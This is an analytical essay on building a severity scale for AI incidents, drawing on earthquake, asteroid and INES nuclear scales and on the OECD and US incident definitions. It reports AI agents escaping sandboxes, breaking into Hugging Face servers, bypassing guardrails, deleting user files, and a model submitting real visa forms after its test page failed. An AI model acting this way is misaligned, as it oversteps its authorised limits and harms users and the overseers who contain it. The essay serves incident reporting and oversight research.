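# An international severity scale for AI incidents: precedents and feasibility

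## What a severity scale measures, and why one is wanted for AI

A severity scale uses ordered levels or numbers to rate how serious an event was. Seismologists give each earthquake a magnitude, and nuclear authorities place events on the seven levels of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). There is no shared international scale for AI incidents, meaning events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Companies, officials and journalists each describe the severity of these incidents in their own terms.

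In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Agents had bypassed guardrails, hijacked websites, set up message boards and escaped from sandboxes, which are closed environments for testing. The episodes varied in severity, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies. Some came from exercises in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave.

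People drew very different conclusions from this. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, asked about the episodes that "most" left out, and complained that the US government had not ordered an investigation or a product recall. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI saw the Hugging Face break-in as a one-off. But the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the most severe incident they had seen, and OpenAI described it as a "warning shot" for itself and the world. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, said that analysis of the summer's incidents had been either very alarmist or far too dismissive.

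A count of incidents is not enough, because it rises with the amount of testing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of the runs in one set of adversarial tests where it could not solve the task any other way. At that rate, a company would log 10,000 escape attempts after about 670,000 runs, and twice as many if it doubled its testing, even if the model did not change. A failed attempt inside a closed test would also add as much to the count as a break-in at another company, although the two differ in the severity that a scale is supposed to measure.

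### Five meanings of "scale"

Part of the trouble is that people use the word for five different instruments.

Magnitude is a single number for the size of an event at its source, and it is the same wherever anyone observes the event. The light output printed on a bulb's box is a magnitude in this sense, because moving the bulb to another room does not change it. The best-known example is Charles Richter's earthquake scale, which takes the logarithm of the shaking that instruments record and corrects for distance.

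Intensity is the strength of an event's effects at a particular place. An earthquake has one magnitude, but its intensity varies from town to town and generally decreases with distance from the source.

An ordinal class puts an event into one of several ranked categories. For example, doctors classify burns by degree. A third-degree burn is worse than a second-degree one, but nobody can say by how much, so it makes no sense to add or average degrees. Many severity scales are ordinal even when their levels are numbered, and people are tempted to do arithmetic with those numbers.

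A warning level rates how dangerous the general situation is. For example, the fire-danger sign at the edge of a forest can point to "extreme" on a day when nothing is burning.

A reporting threshold is the point above which someone must notify an authority of an incident. In many countries, a driver must tell the police about a crash that injures someone but not about a scraped bumper. The threshold only separates incidents that must be reported from those that need not be, and lawmakers can define it using any of the other four instruments.

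An episode that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 illustrates how little the five need to agree. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had told a model under test to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model filled out the real form on the State Department's live website instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way during May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

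The intensity at the State Department was therefore close to zero. The warning level might still reasonably go up, because a model that responds to a broken test page by looking for the real one could do the same where the real page matters more. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and a White House task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The incident's class depends on the classification scheme. Nobody has settled whether magnitude should measure the 20 forms, the one bypassed restriction, or something about the model's abilities.

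Thresholds can also miss an event altogether. OpenAI confirmed in 2026 that its agents had filled a German wiki. The company had signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the event fits neither category cleanly. On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

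### The OECD's ladder of definitions

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published the closest thing to an agreed international vocabulary for AI incidents. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) drafted five definitions, drawing on more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws.

| Term | Kind of harm | What the draft definition requires |
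|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Potential | The event could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | Potential | The event could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |
| AI incident | Actual | The event leads, directly or indirectly, to injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment |
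| Serious AI incident | Actual | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a serious form of the other harms |
| AI disaster | Actual | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources |

The definitions mainly separate harm that happened from harm that could have happened. Every disaster is also a serious incident, and every serious incident is also an incident. Hazards, which cover harm that could have happened, are ranked separately, so the definitions give no way to decide whether an event that could plausibly have killed a thousand people ranks above or below one that did minor damage.

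The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, a database built from news reports, applies this division. (Its entries do not represent the OECD's official views, and AI generates the explanations of its labels.) OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes direct harm to users and their businesses, as the definition of an incident requires. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), which covers a company's warning about future models, has "AI hazard" in its "Severity" field because the risk was credible and no harm had yet occurred. An agent that escaped control but hurt nobody could receive the same label, so the field records whether harm has occurred and gives little information about severity in the ordinary sense.

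The definitions also give few anchors, the concrete figures or examples that fix what a level means. One death makes an incident serious, and the next level is reached only when a whole community struggles to cope. The definition is very broad at the lower end, since harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation. Perset and Aranda leave the meaning of "serious" to each jurisdiction. That was probably needed to reach agreement, and it suits definitions meant to fit many legal systems, but two countries could apply the same words to the same event and reach different levels. OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a companion piece, lists geographic scale, reversibility and the potential to recur among the dimensions of harm. Of these, only reversibility appears explicitly in the definition of a serious incident, and only for infrastructure.

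### Near misses and control failures

Two further terms matter for the events of 2026. A near miss is an event in which a safeguard or luck narrowly prevents serious harm. A control failure is an event in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, whether or not harm follows.

The OECD counts near misses as hazards. In October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) took a different starting point. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent does something significant that nobody instructed, and thereby undermines the rules or safeguards its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI.) The definition excludes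 actions that an attacker directed, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, and does not require that anyone outside the company was affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

The two vocabularies therefore define a near miss differently. For the OECD it is an event that nearly caused harm, and for the US agencies it is one in which the operator nearly lost control of the agent. The visa applications look like a control incident under the American definition, as Hoefer argues, but like a hazard at most under the OECD's. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes an attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT between December 2025 and February 2026 to breach nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. That is plainly an incident under the OECD's definition,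 but it would fall outside the American one, however much damage it did, because the AI was following a person's instructions.

There are good precedents for counting a containment failure as an incident whether or not anyone came close to injury. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites a US nuclear utility that notified the regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment facility had not worked for eight hours. It also cites rules under which the National Institutes of Health treats any escape of an organism from containment, even a spill, as an incident.

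This choice largely determines what an AI scale would look like. A scale based on harm alone would put most of the episodes that companies were investigating in September 2026 at or near the bottom. One based on control could give those episodes different ratings, but it would be of little use for rating the Mexican case.

### Who has asked for an AI scale

The physicist Tommaso Dorigo explicitly called for a scale to rate AI threats in *A Torino Scale for Artificial Intelligence and What to Do with It*, a Science 2.0 blog post from around 2023, shortly after he signed an open letter for a moratorium on AI development. The Torino scale rates asteroid impact threats from 0 to 10. Dorigo proposed rating AI threats similarly, by combining a band of likelihood with one of three levels of severity. Low-severity threats score 0 to 4 and medium ones 4 to 8. A threat to the existence of humankind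 scores 10 if its probability is above 1 in 10,000, and 9 if it is lower.

Under these rules, an existential threat with a probability of 1 in 5,000 gets the same 10 as one with even odds, and an existential threat with a probability of one in a million outranks every lesser disruption, however likely. Dorigo aimed to start a disciplined discussion, and conceded that the likelihoods were arbitrary, that the severity levels were debatable and that nobody should allocate resources based on them. The proposal sets a warning level for things that might happen. It has no procedure for rating an event that has already happened, which is what people wanted after Hugging Face.

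No official body appears to have proposed a "Richter scale" or an "INES for AI", and none has adopted one. Unofficial schemes exist, including a set of warning levels from 0 to 5 on which IST placed the summer's incidents at Level 2. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to establish severity scoring for control incidents and near misses, and name "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work. The advice is voluntary, and if each company devises its own scoring, scores from different companies will not be comparable.

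### What a scale would be for

The most obvious job of a severity scale is to tell the public how serious an incident was. The International Atomic Energy Agency created INES in 1990 to help people communicate consistently about the safety significance of nuclear events, as *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) recounts. AI has no such scale, and the attention an incident gets seems to depend heavily on who reports it. Digital Spirits suggests that the Hugging Face break-in got policymakers' attention partly because the companies themselves stressed that it mattered. Anthropic had reported in April that its Claude Mythos Preview model had escaped a sandbox, but the account was deep in a 244-page document and drew little reaction. A routine rating would have added a severity number to that account, though readers might still have missed it.

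A severity scale is also wanted for comparing incidents over time, which is harder. Raw incident counts mix people's readiness to report, the amount of AI in use and the actual rate of harm, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. A severity rating does not directly separate these factors, but it would let analysts check whether serious events are becoming more common, provided that the levels keep the same meaning from year to year. The OECD has worked on the form of the reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) cut 88 possible criteria to 29, of which seven are mandatory. Countries remain free to respond as they like.

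A rating can also trigger a response. NIST, NSA and CISA already note that some of their recommended practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. A scale might help engineers learn from incidents by identifying which ones deserve a full investigation, but severity is a small part of that work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that aviation investigators use to sort the causes of accidents into four levels, with organisational influences at the top. Near misses are valuable, in Hoefer's account, because they can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, rather than what failed once in an accident.

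These purposes conflict. The public wants a rating within days, but the facts can take months to emerge. For example, a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Comparing incidents also requires fixed criteria, but a government deciding when to intervene will want to change the threshold as models become more capable.

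The sharpest conflict is between learning from incidents and imposing consequences for them. Engineers need a candid account of what failed, who knew and when, but Hoefer observes that the same account could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company that expects a high rating to bring an investigation has a reason to play down the event. It may also have a reason to say less before anything goes wrong. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* acknowledges that, under its own proposal, AI providers could reduce the number of incidents they must report by making as few claims as possible about the safety of their systems.

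## Earthquakes and asteroids: scales built on a physical quantity

A company can play down what its AI agents did, but seismometers record an earthquake whether or not anyone reports it. Seismologists took more than forty years to turn those recordings into a single magnitude scale that works for earthquakes of every size. Their experience suggests what a magnitude scale for AI incidents would need.

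### Richter's local magnitude

Until the 1930s, seismologists compared earthquakes mainly by their effects near the epicentre, the point on the surface above where the rock starts to break. Richter (1935), in *An Instrumental Earthquake Magnitude Scale*, objected that these effects also depend on the type of ground and the depth of the earthquake. The method was unworkable in southern California, where many earthquakes struck almost unpopulated districts or the sea floor. (Harm is a similarly poor measure when an AI agent breaks its limits inside a closed test, where there is nobody for it to hurt.) Richter wanted to separate large, moderate and small earthquakes using instruments alone, and he neither expected nor needed precision.

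The reasoning starts from an idealised case in which two earthquakes of different sizes happen at exactly the same spot. Every seismograph should record two traces, one an enlarged copy of the other, and the enlargement should be the same at every station. The ratio between the two traces measures the relative size of the earthquakes. Real earthquakes happen in different places, so the method also needs a correction for distance.

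Richter's procedure has three steps:

1. Record the earthquake on a standard instrument. The southern California stations had seismometers of one design, which magnified the motion of the ground about 2,800 times. Measure the largest swing on the trace, in millimetres.
2. Take the logarithm of that swing to base 10, so that each tenfold increase adds one unit.
3. Correct for distance by subtracting the logarithm of the swing that a very small "standard" earthquake would produce at the same distance. Richter worked out these values from the earthquakes of January 1932 and printed them in a table.

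As a formula:

ML = log₁₀ A − log₁₀ A₀(d)

Here ML is the local magnitude, A is the largest swing, and A₀(d) is the swing of the standard earthquake at distance d. Richter defined the standard earthquake as one that produces a swing of a thousandth of a millimetre at 100 kilometres, so log₁₀ A₀ there is −3. A swing of 1 millimetre at that distance means magnitude 3, and 10 millimetres means magnitude 4.

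For example, an earthquake might produce a swing of 5 millimetres at 225 kilometres. The logarithm of 5 is 0.70, and the table gives −3.68 for that distance, so the magnitude is 0.70 − (−3.68) = 4.38.

The method is only useful if different stations get the same magnitude for the same earthquake, and they roughly did. Six stations, between 39 and 345 kilometres away, recorded an earthquake on 15 February 1932. The largest swing recorded was thirty times the smallest, but the six magnitudes all fell between 3.13 and 3.54.

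Some of this was arbitrary, as Richter admitted. A scale in physical units would have been better, but the data for one did not exist yet. The distance table also came from a small group of earthquakes in a single region. *The Richter scale* (Boore, 1989) describes a later analysis of over 9,000 readings from almost 1,000 earthquakes, which found the table remarkably accurate given how little data went into it, though somewhat off at distances below 40 and above 200 kilometres. Boore also warned that the corrections apply only to southern California, and that people had often used them elsewhere without checking.

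Each additional unit of magnitude means ten times the amplitude, but the energy rises faster. Richter's idealised case implied a hundredfold increase in energy per unit. Seismologists later adopted the relation log₁₀ E = 1.5M + 11.8, quoted in *A Moment Magnitude Scale* (Hanks and Kanamori, 1979), where E is the energy in ergs and M is the magnitude. One unit therefore multiplies the energy by 10^1.5, or about 32, and two units multiply it by 1,000.

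### Saturation and moment magnitude

Richter's scale does a poor job of distinguishing between the largest earthquakes. The swing it measures comes mostly from waves that take about a second to complete a cycle. A very large earthquake releases much of its extra energy in slower waves, and the one-second waves hardly grow. Beyond a certain size, earthquakes therefore get almost the same number, an effect seismologists call saturation. Hanks and Kanamori put the ceiling near 7 for Richter's local magnitude and at about 8.3 for a related scale that uses surface waves.

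Saturation had serious consequences in Japan on 11 March 2011. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) explains that the agency used a quick magnitude, calculated from waves with periods of up to about five seconds, because it was available within three minutes. The result, 7.9, looked right because researchers had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that region. The final figure was 9.0, which corresponds to about 45 times as much energy.

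The agency had calculated its tsunami forecast from the lower number. It predicted waves of three metres for Fukushima Prefecture, where a gauge at Soma later recorded at least 9.3 metres. The agency raised its forecasts 25 minutes after the first warning, when an offshore buoy showed the sea rising rapidly. The agency has said that the low forecast may have led some people to think the waves would not top the seawalls, and may have delayed evacuation. About 20,000 people died or went missing in the disaster.

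Since 2013, the agency has assumed the largest earthquake it considers possible in the area whenever the first magnitude could be too low. It then describes the expected wave as "huge" instead of giving a height in metres, and revises the warning when better data arrive. A similar rule might suit provisional ratings of AI incidents, since investigators often do not know in the first days how far an agent got.

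The lasting fix for saturation was to stop relying on the height of a trace and estimate what happened at the fault. USGS's *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*, a guide from the US Geological Survey, gives the calculation in two steps:

M₀ = rigidity × area × slip

Mw = ⅔ (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1)

M₀ is the seismic moment, in newton-metres. Rigidity is the stiffness of the rock, area is the area of the fault that moved, and slip is the distance it moved. Mw is the moment magnitude, which rises by 0.2 when rigidity, area or slip doubles.

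If the San Andreas Fault in California broke along its whole length of about 1,400 kilometres, to a depth of 15 kilometres, and slipped by 10 metres, the moment would be 6.3 × 10²¹ newton-metres, assuming a typical rock rigidity of 30 billion pascals. That gives a magnitude of 8.47, matching the USGS figure for this scenario.

Hanks and Kanamori chose their formula so that moment magnitude matches the older scales in the range where those work. Above that range, it changed how earthquakes ranked. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake had a moment magnitude of 7.7, so it no longer counted as "great" (magnitude 8 or more). Moment magnitude also takes longer to calculate. In 2011 the shaking overwhelmed most of the sensitive seismometers in Japan, and the Japan Meteorological Agency had no moment magnitude until about 50 minutes after the earthquake.

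### Mercalli intensity and the limits of magnitude

Seismologists kept a separate scale for effects. The version used in the United States is the Modified Mercalli Intensity Scale, which Harry Wood and Frank Neumann developed in 1931. It runs from I, for shaking that people barely notice, to XII, for total destruction. According to USGS's *The Modified Mercalli Intensity Scale*, the lower levels depend on what people felt, such as whether they woke up, and the higher ones on damage to structures. The scale is an ordinal ranking with no mathematical basis.

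Its criteria have also changed. Building practices are different from those of 1931, so the same damage no longer implies the same shaking. Seismologists found that several of the original signs of level X and above reflected unstable ground more than strong shaking, and USGS now gives those signs less weight. USGS still considers intensity more meaningful than magnitude to nonscientists, because intensity describes what happened where they were.

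Two earthquakes in 2010 illustrate the difference. In January, an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 in Haiti killed over 200,000 people. In September, one of magnitude 7.1 struck near Darfield in New Zealand, 40 kilometres from the city of Christchurch, and killed nobody. The Royal Society of New Zealand's *The Darfield Earthquake* (2010) attributes this partly to luck, because the earthquake came at 4:35 on a Saturday morning and the masonry fell into empty streets. New Zealand's building standards also helped. The NZ Herald listed further differences: Haiti was much poorer, its earthquake was only 25 kilometres from the capital, and the ground there seemed to have moved more violently.

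Five months later, according to the history site NZHistory, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck 10 kilometres from the centre of Christchurch at 12:51 on a Tuesday afternoon and killed 185 people. It released roughly a sixteenth of the energy of the Darfield earthquake.

Of the two New Zealand earthquakes, Darfield had the larger magnitude, but Christchurch killed more people. Seismologists don't have to decide which was more serious, because they publish both kinds of number. People who want a single severity number for AI incidents would have to choose between measuring the size of the event and measuring the harm it caused. The choice matters most for an agent that breaks out of its limits and happens to reach nothing important, because that incident, like Darfield, would rank higher by size than by harm.

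### Estimating rare disasters from common small events

Magnitude has a use that intensity does not. In Gutenberg and Richter (1944), *Frequency of earthquakes in California*, the problem was that estimates of how often destructive earthquakes strike relied on a very imperfect historical record. Large earthquakes are too rare for anyone to learn their rate by waiting. But small ones are common, and the numbers of small and large earthquakes follow a regular pattern. Felzer (2008), in *Calculating California seismicity rates*, gives it as:

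log₁₀ N = a − bM

The Gutenberg–Richter law is log₁₀ N = a − bM, where N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or greater in a given period. The constant a reflects how active the region is, and b reflects the ratio of small earthquakes to large ones. When b is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

World averages show how well it works. The yearly counts in the table come from IRIS, a consortium of seismological institutions, except for one from Infoplease's *Frequency of Earthquakes Worldwide*, which reproduces official US figures.

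| Magnitude | Earthquakes a year in this band | Earthquakes a year in this band or above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5.9 | 1,319 | 1,471 |
| 6 to 6.9 | 134 | 152 |
| 7 to 7.9 | 17 | 18 |
| 8 or more | 1 | 1 |

The first two totals alone give an estimate of b. The first, 1,471, is 9.7 times the second, 152, so b is about 0.99. Dividing 152 by 9.7 predicts about 16 earthquakes a year of magnitude 7 or more, and dividing by 9.7 again predicts between one and two of magnitude 8 or more. The actual averages are 18 and one.

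It would be very valuable to estimate how often an AI catastrophe will happen from thousands of minor episodes in the same way. But the method depends on several conditions that earthquakes meet unusually well.

The most basic requirement is that the whole scale measure one quantity in even steps. The calculation above works because the step from 5 to 6 means the same as the step from 7 to 8, and it would be meaningless on an ordinal scale, where steps need not be equal.

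Observers also have to record every event above some known size. Seismologists call this size the magnitude of completeness, and *SeismoStats* (2025), a paper on software for such estimates, warns that a and b come out wrong without it. If instruments had missed half of the earthquakes between magnitude 5 and 5.9, the same calculation would predict 28 a year of magnitude 7 or more, and five of magnitude 8 or more. Adding many small events to the count would cause the opposite error and make disasters look rarer than they are.

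Even seismologists have trouble keeping complete records. *Is Earthquake Replenishment Sufficient for Unbiased b-Value Estimation?* (2026) describes how small aftershocks are missing from the records just after a large earthquake because their waves overlap with those of earlier events. Analysts can raise the minimum magnitude they include, but this discards much of their data. Counts can also grow without any change in seismic activity. USGS's *Why are we having so many (or so few) earthquakes?* attributes the growing number of earthquakes in its catalogue to the growing number of instruments. AI companies decide how much they test and what they disclose, so nobody knows the severity above which their incident records are complete.

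Extrapolating from past events also requires that the future resemble the past. The British Geological Survey's *Is Earthquake Activity Increasing?* explains that earthquake rates hold steady because the slow movement of tectonic plates drives them. The risks of a technology can change, as they did with nuclear power. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* found that after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the median cost of a nuclear accident (among those above $20 million) fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the most extreme accidents became more likely. Extrapolating from the accidents before 1980 would have badly underestimated the risk of an accident like Fukushima. AI models and their safeguards change several times a year, so of all the conditions, I expect this one to fail most clearly for AI.

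Finally, the largest events have to come from the same process as the small ones. Seismologists still argue about whether they do. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) reports that earthquake catalogues generally follow the law, but also describes a theory that some of the largest earthquakes are "dragon-kings", outliers that grow by a different mechanism. *New Approach to the Characterization of Mmax* notes that there are too few large earthquakes to settle how the law bends at the largest magnitudes. *Unifying the Gutenberg-Richter Law with Probabilistic Catalog Completeness* (Li, Wang and Sornette, 2025) found that b also varies by region. A value from one place can therefore mislead in another.

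Nuclear accidents also seem to include dragon-kings. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* rated accidents by the radiation they released, using a continuous magnitude scale that critics of INES have proposed as a replacement. The four largest (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym) were well above what the smaller ones predicted, perhaps because an accident runs away once enough safeguards have failed. The evidence is weak because the analysis used only 15 accidents. But many people fear a similar runaway from AI, and if they are right, a count of small failures would underestimate the danger.

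### The Torino scale

All of these scales apply to earthquakes that have already happened. The Torino scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999, instead rates asteroids that have not hit Earth and almost certainly never will. Its levels combine the probability of a collision with the energy of the impact, and NASA describes them as follows.

| Level | Zone | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
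| 0 | No hazard | The chance of a collision is effectively zero, or the object is too small to matter |
| 1 | Normal | A routine discovery, with a collision extremely unlikely |
| 2 to 4 | Meriting attention by astronomers | A fairly close pass; levels 3 and 4 require at least a 1% chance of a collision, with local destruction at 3 and regional devastation at 4 |
| 5 to 7 | Threatening | A serious but uncertain threat, regional at 5 and global at 6 and 7 |
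| 8 to 10 | Certain collision | Local destruction at 8, regional devastation at 9 and a global climatic catastrophe at 10 |

Both inputs are physical quantities. The energy depends on the asteroid's mass and speed. The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)* compares an asteroid the size of a basketball court to a one-megaton nuclear bomb, and says that one a kilometre wide would be tens of thousands of times more explosive. Astronomers get the probability by calculating the range of orbits that fit their observations and the share of those orbits that hit the Earth.

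The levels are still ordinal, and their order involves a judgement. A collision that is certain and would destroy one locality gets an 8, while a possible global catastrophe gets at most a 7. The level does not depend on how soon the encounter would happen, although the advice attached to it sometimes does. At levels 3 and 4, for instance, the advice is that the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away.

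The asteroid Apophis has had the highest rating so far. Astronomers discovered it in 2004, and early calculations led them to rate it level 4 because of a possible collision in 2029, according to Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System*. The rating fell as further observations narrowed down the orbit, and astronomers have since ruled out that collision.

Only astronomers' knowledge of the asteroid had changed. This rise and fall is normal. As the range of possible paths shrinks, the Earth takes up a larger share of that range as long as it stays inside, so the probability of impact rises. Then the Earth usually falls outside the range, and the probability drops sharply. Richard Binzel, who devised the scale, compared this pattern in Science News Explores' *Killers from Outer Space* to watching a baseball that seems to be heading for your head but turns out to be a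 foul ball. Astronomers revised the scale's wording in 2005 to stress that more tracking almost always lowers a rating to 0 (Rayl, 2005).

### Does AI have the inputs for a Torino scale?

In a Science 2.0 post from around 2023, Tommaso Dorigo proposed using this design for AI threats, but admitted that there was no way to quantify either their probability or the damage they would do. This is still true of AI threats in general.

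Two astronomers with the same observations will calculate about the same probability of an asteroid collision, and further observations will improve both estimates. AI has no equivalent of an orbit to calculate. The closest equivalent is a measured failure rate, such as the share of test runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox. But that rate describes one model in one set of tests, and nobody knows how to convert it into the probability of a disaster outside them. Dorigo had to rely on judgement, and rated the odds for AI weapons as low, medium and high over three successive time frames, to err on the side of caution.

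The damage is no easier to calculate in advance. An asteroid's energy doesn't depend on who observes it, but the harm an AI system could do depends on what it can reach, what it can do there and how quickly people respond. Investigators can count deaths or costs after an incident, but a Torino rating requires the figure beforehand. Dorigo could offer only severity levels described in words instead.

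Because it has no inputs, Dorigo's scale also cannot lower the rating of an existential threat in response to evidence that the threat is unlikely, as the real Torino scale did for Apophis. On the Torino scale, even an enormous asteroid gets a 0 if the chance of a collision is low enough. Dorigo's version gives existential threats at least a 9, and Dorigo writes that a misaligned superintelligence must get a very high value regardless of its likelihood.

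## Nuclear events: the INES scale

Nuclear regulators often have to rate events that hurt nobody. They check which safeguards still worked and how many more would have had to fail to cause an accident. Unlike a Torino rating, this doesn't require estimating a probability. Regulators rate these events on the same seven-level scale used for Chernobyl.

### Origin and levels

Several accidents at nuclear facilities in the 1980s attracted media attention around the world, and governments needed a consistent way to explain how dangerous such events were. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency first convened a group of experts in 1989, according to *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a web page by the Australian radiation regulator, ARPANSA. The group drew on the experience of France and Japan, which already had national scales,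 and produced INES in 1990. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) sets out the rules in about 200 pages.

The table gives an example of each level. Those for Levels 2 to 4 come from the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below scale | A reactor shuts down automatically and everything responds normally |
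| 1 | Anomaly | A reactor runs for 18 days with the valves of an emergency spray system closed by mistake |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006: part of the emergency power supply fails |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellos, Spain, 1989: a fire knocks out safety systems |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux, France, 1980: some fuel melts, but nothing leaves the site |
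| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986; Fukushima, Japan, 2011 |

The designers wanted each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. They also wanted a clear gap between Chernobyl and lesser accidents, which is why Three Mile Island is rated only Level 5. But no single quantity measures severity across all seven levels, because events as different as a closed valve and a radiation burn have no common unit. INES as a whole is therefore an ordinal scale, even though some of its thresholds rise in tenfold steps.

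INES covers only the safety of civil uses of radiation. It leaves out sabotage and other malicious acts, much as the American definition of an AI control incident leaves out actions that an attacker directed. A worker's death from a fall at a nuclear plant does not count either.

### Harm to people and the environment

Raters apply up to three tests to each event, and the highest result becomes the rating.

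One test covers harm to people and the environment. For large accidents, it depends on how much radioactive material escaped into the air, not on how much radiation people received. A fast evacuation can keep doses low after a very large release, and a rating based on doses would make such an accident look minor.

The unit is the terabecquerel (TBq), a trillion atomic decays per second. Some radioactive substances are far more dangerous than others, so raters convert each one into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. They multiply caesium-137 by 40, strontium-90 by 20 and plutonium-239 by 10,000. Noble gases, which disperse without building up in the body, count as zero.

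A release of tens to hundreds of terabecquerels is Level 4. Level 5 starts at about 500, Level 6 at about 5,000 and Level 7 at about 50,000. The IAEA manual keeps these boundaries approximate because early estimates of a release are rough.

For smaller events, raters look at doses and the number of people exposed. A non-fatal radiation injury, such as a severe burn to the hand, means at least Level 3. One death from radiation means at least Level 4, more than three deaths Level 5, and more than about 30 Level 6. In one of the manual's worked examples, two people took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine for scrap and four people eventually died, which is rated Level 5, the same as Three Mile Island.

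### Damage inside the plant

Another test covers the barriers and controls inside large facilities. If more than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel melts, the event is Level 5 even if no radioactive material leaves the building.

The manual's example of a core melt closely follows Three Mile Island. More than 10 per cent of the fuel melted, but the containment building held, and nobody outside the site could have received more than 0.8 millisieverts. A dose to one member of the public is rated Level 2 only above 10 millisieverts, and on doses alone this event would have been Level 0. The scale also tests for damage inside the plant because such an event destroys the main protection against a large release and leaves only the last barrier to prevent a disaster.

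### Defence in depth

The remaining test rates defence in depth, the use of several independent safeguards to protect a plant so that no single failure causes harm. Cynthia Jones of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in Scientific American's *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown?* that the test covers how the safety provisions worked and "how close the event was to causing a problem". Without it, most events would be rated Level 0 because they are failures of equipment or procedure that hurt nobody.

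For a reactor in operation, the rating depends on whether something happened that the safety systems had to respond to, which the manual calls an initiator, and whether they were able to respond. The table gives the ratings for the most common kind of initiator, which engineers expect at least once in the life of the plant, such as a failure of the electricity grid.

| State of the safety systems | The initiator happened | It did not happen |
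|---|---|---|
| Fully working | 0 | 0 |
| At the minimum the plant's rules allow | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Below that minimum, but still enough | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Not enough | At least 3, as an accident | 3 |

Suppose a reactor has four diesel generators in case the grid fails. If the grid fails and all four start, the event is Level 0. If one generator fails a routine test, that is also Level 0. But if staff discover that all four have been out of order for a month, the event is probably Level 3, even if the grid worked throughout, because the plant had no protection against a common problem.

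If a rare initiator occurs, the rating can be higher, because preventing it was supposed to be one of the safeguards. Broken protection against a rare initiator that has not occurred matters less, so the rating is lower.

Raters can then add one level for problems that may have weakened several safeguards at once, such as bad procedures, a poor safety culture or a single cause that disables several devices.

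At other facilities, such as reprocessing plants, raters count the independent safety layers that remain. If the worst possible accident would be Level 5 or higher, they rate an event Level 1 when three layers remain, Level 2 when two remain, and Level 3 when one or none remains. A layer should fail only about once in a hundred times it is needed, and two safeguards that depend on the same support system may count as one.

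An AI company could try to count a sandbox, a network filter and a monitoring system in this way. But the method relies on a safety analysis from before the event, in which engineers estimated how often each challenge occurs and how reliably each safeguard works. It would also be hard to say whether two AI monitors are independent if they run on similar models.

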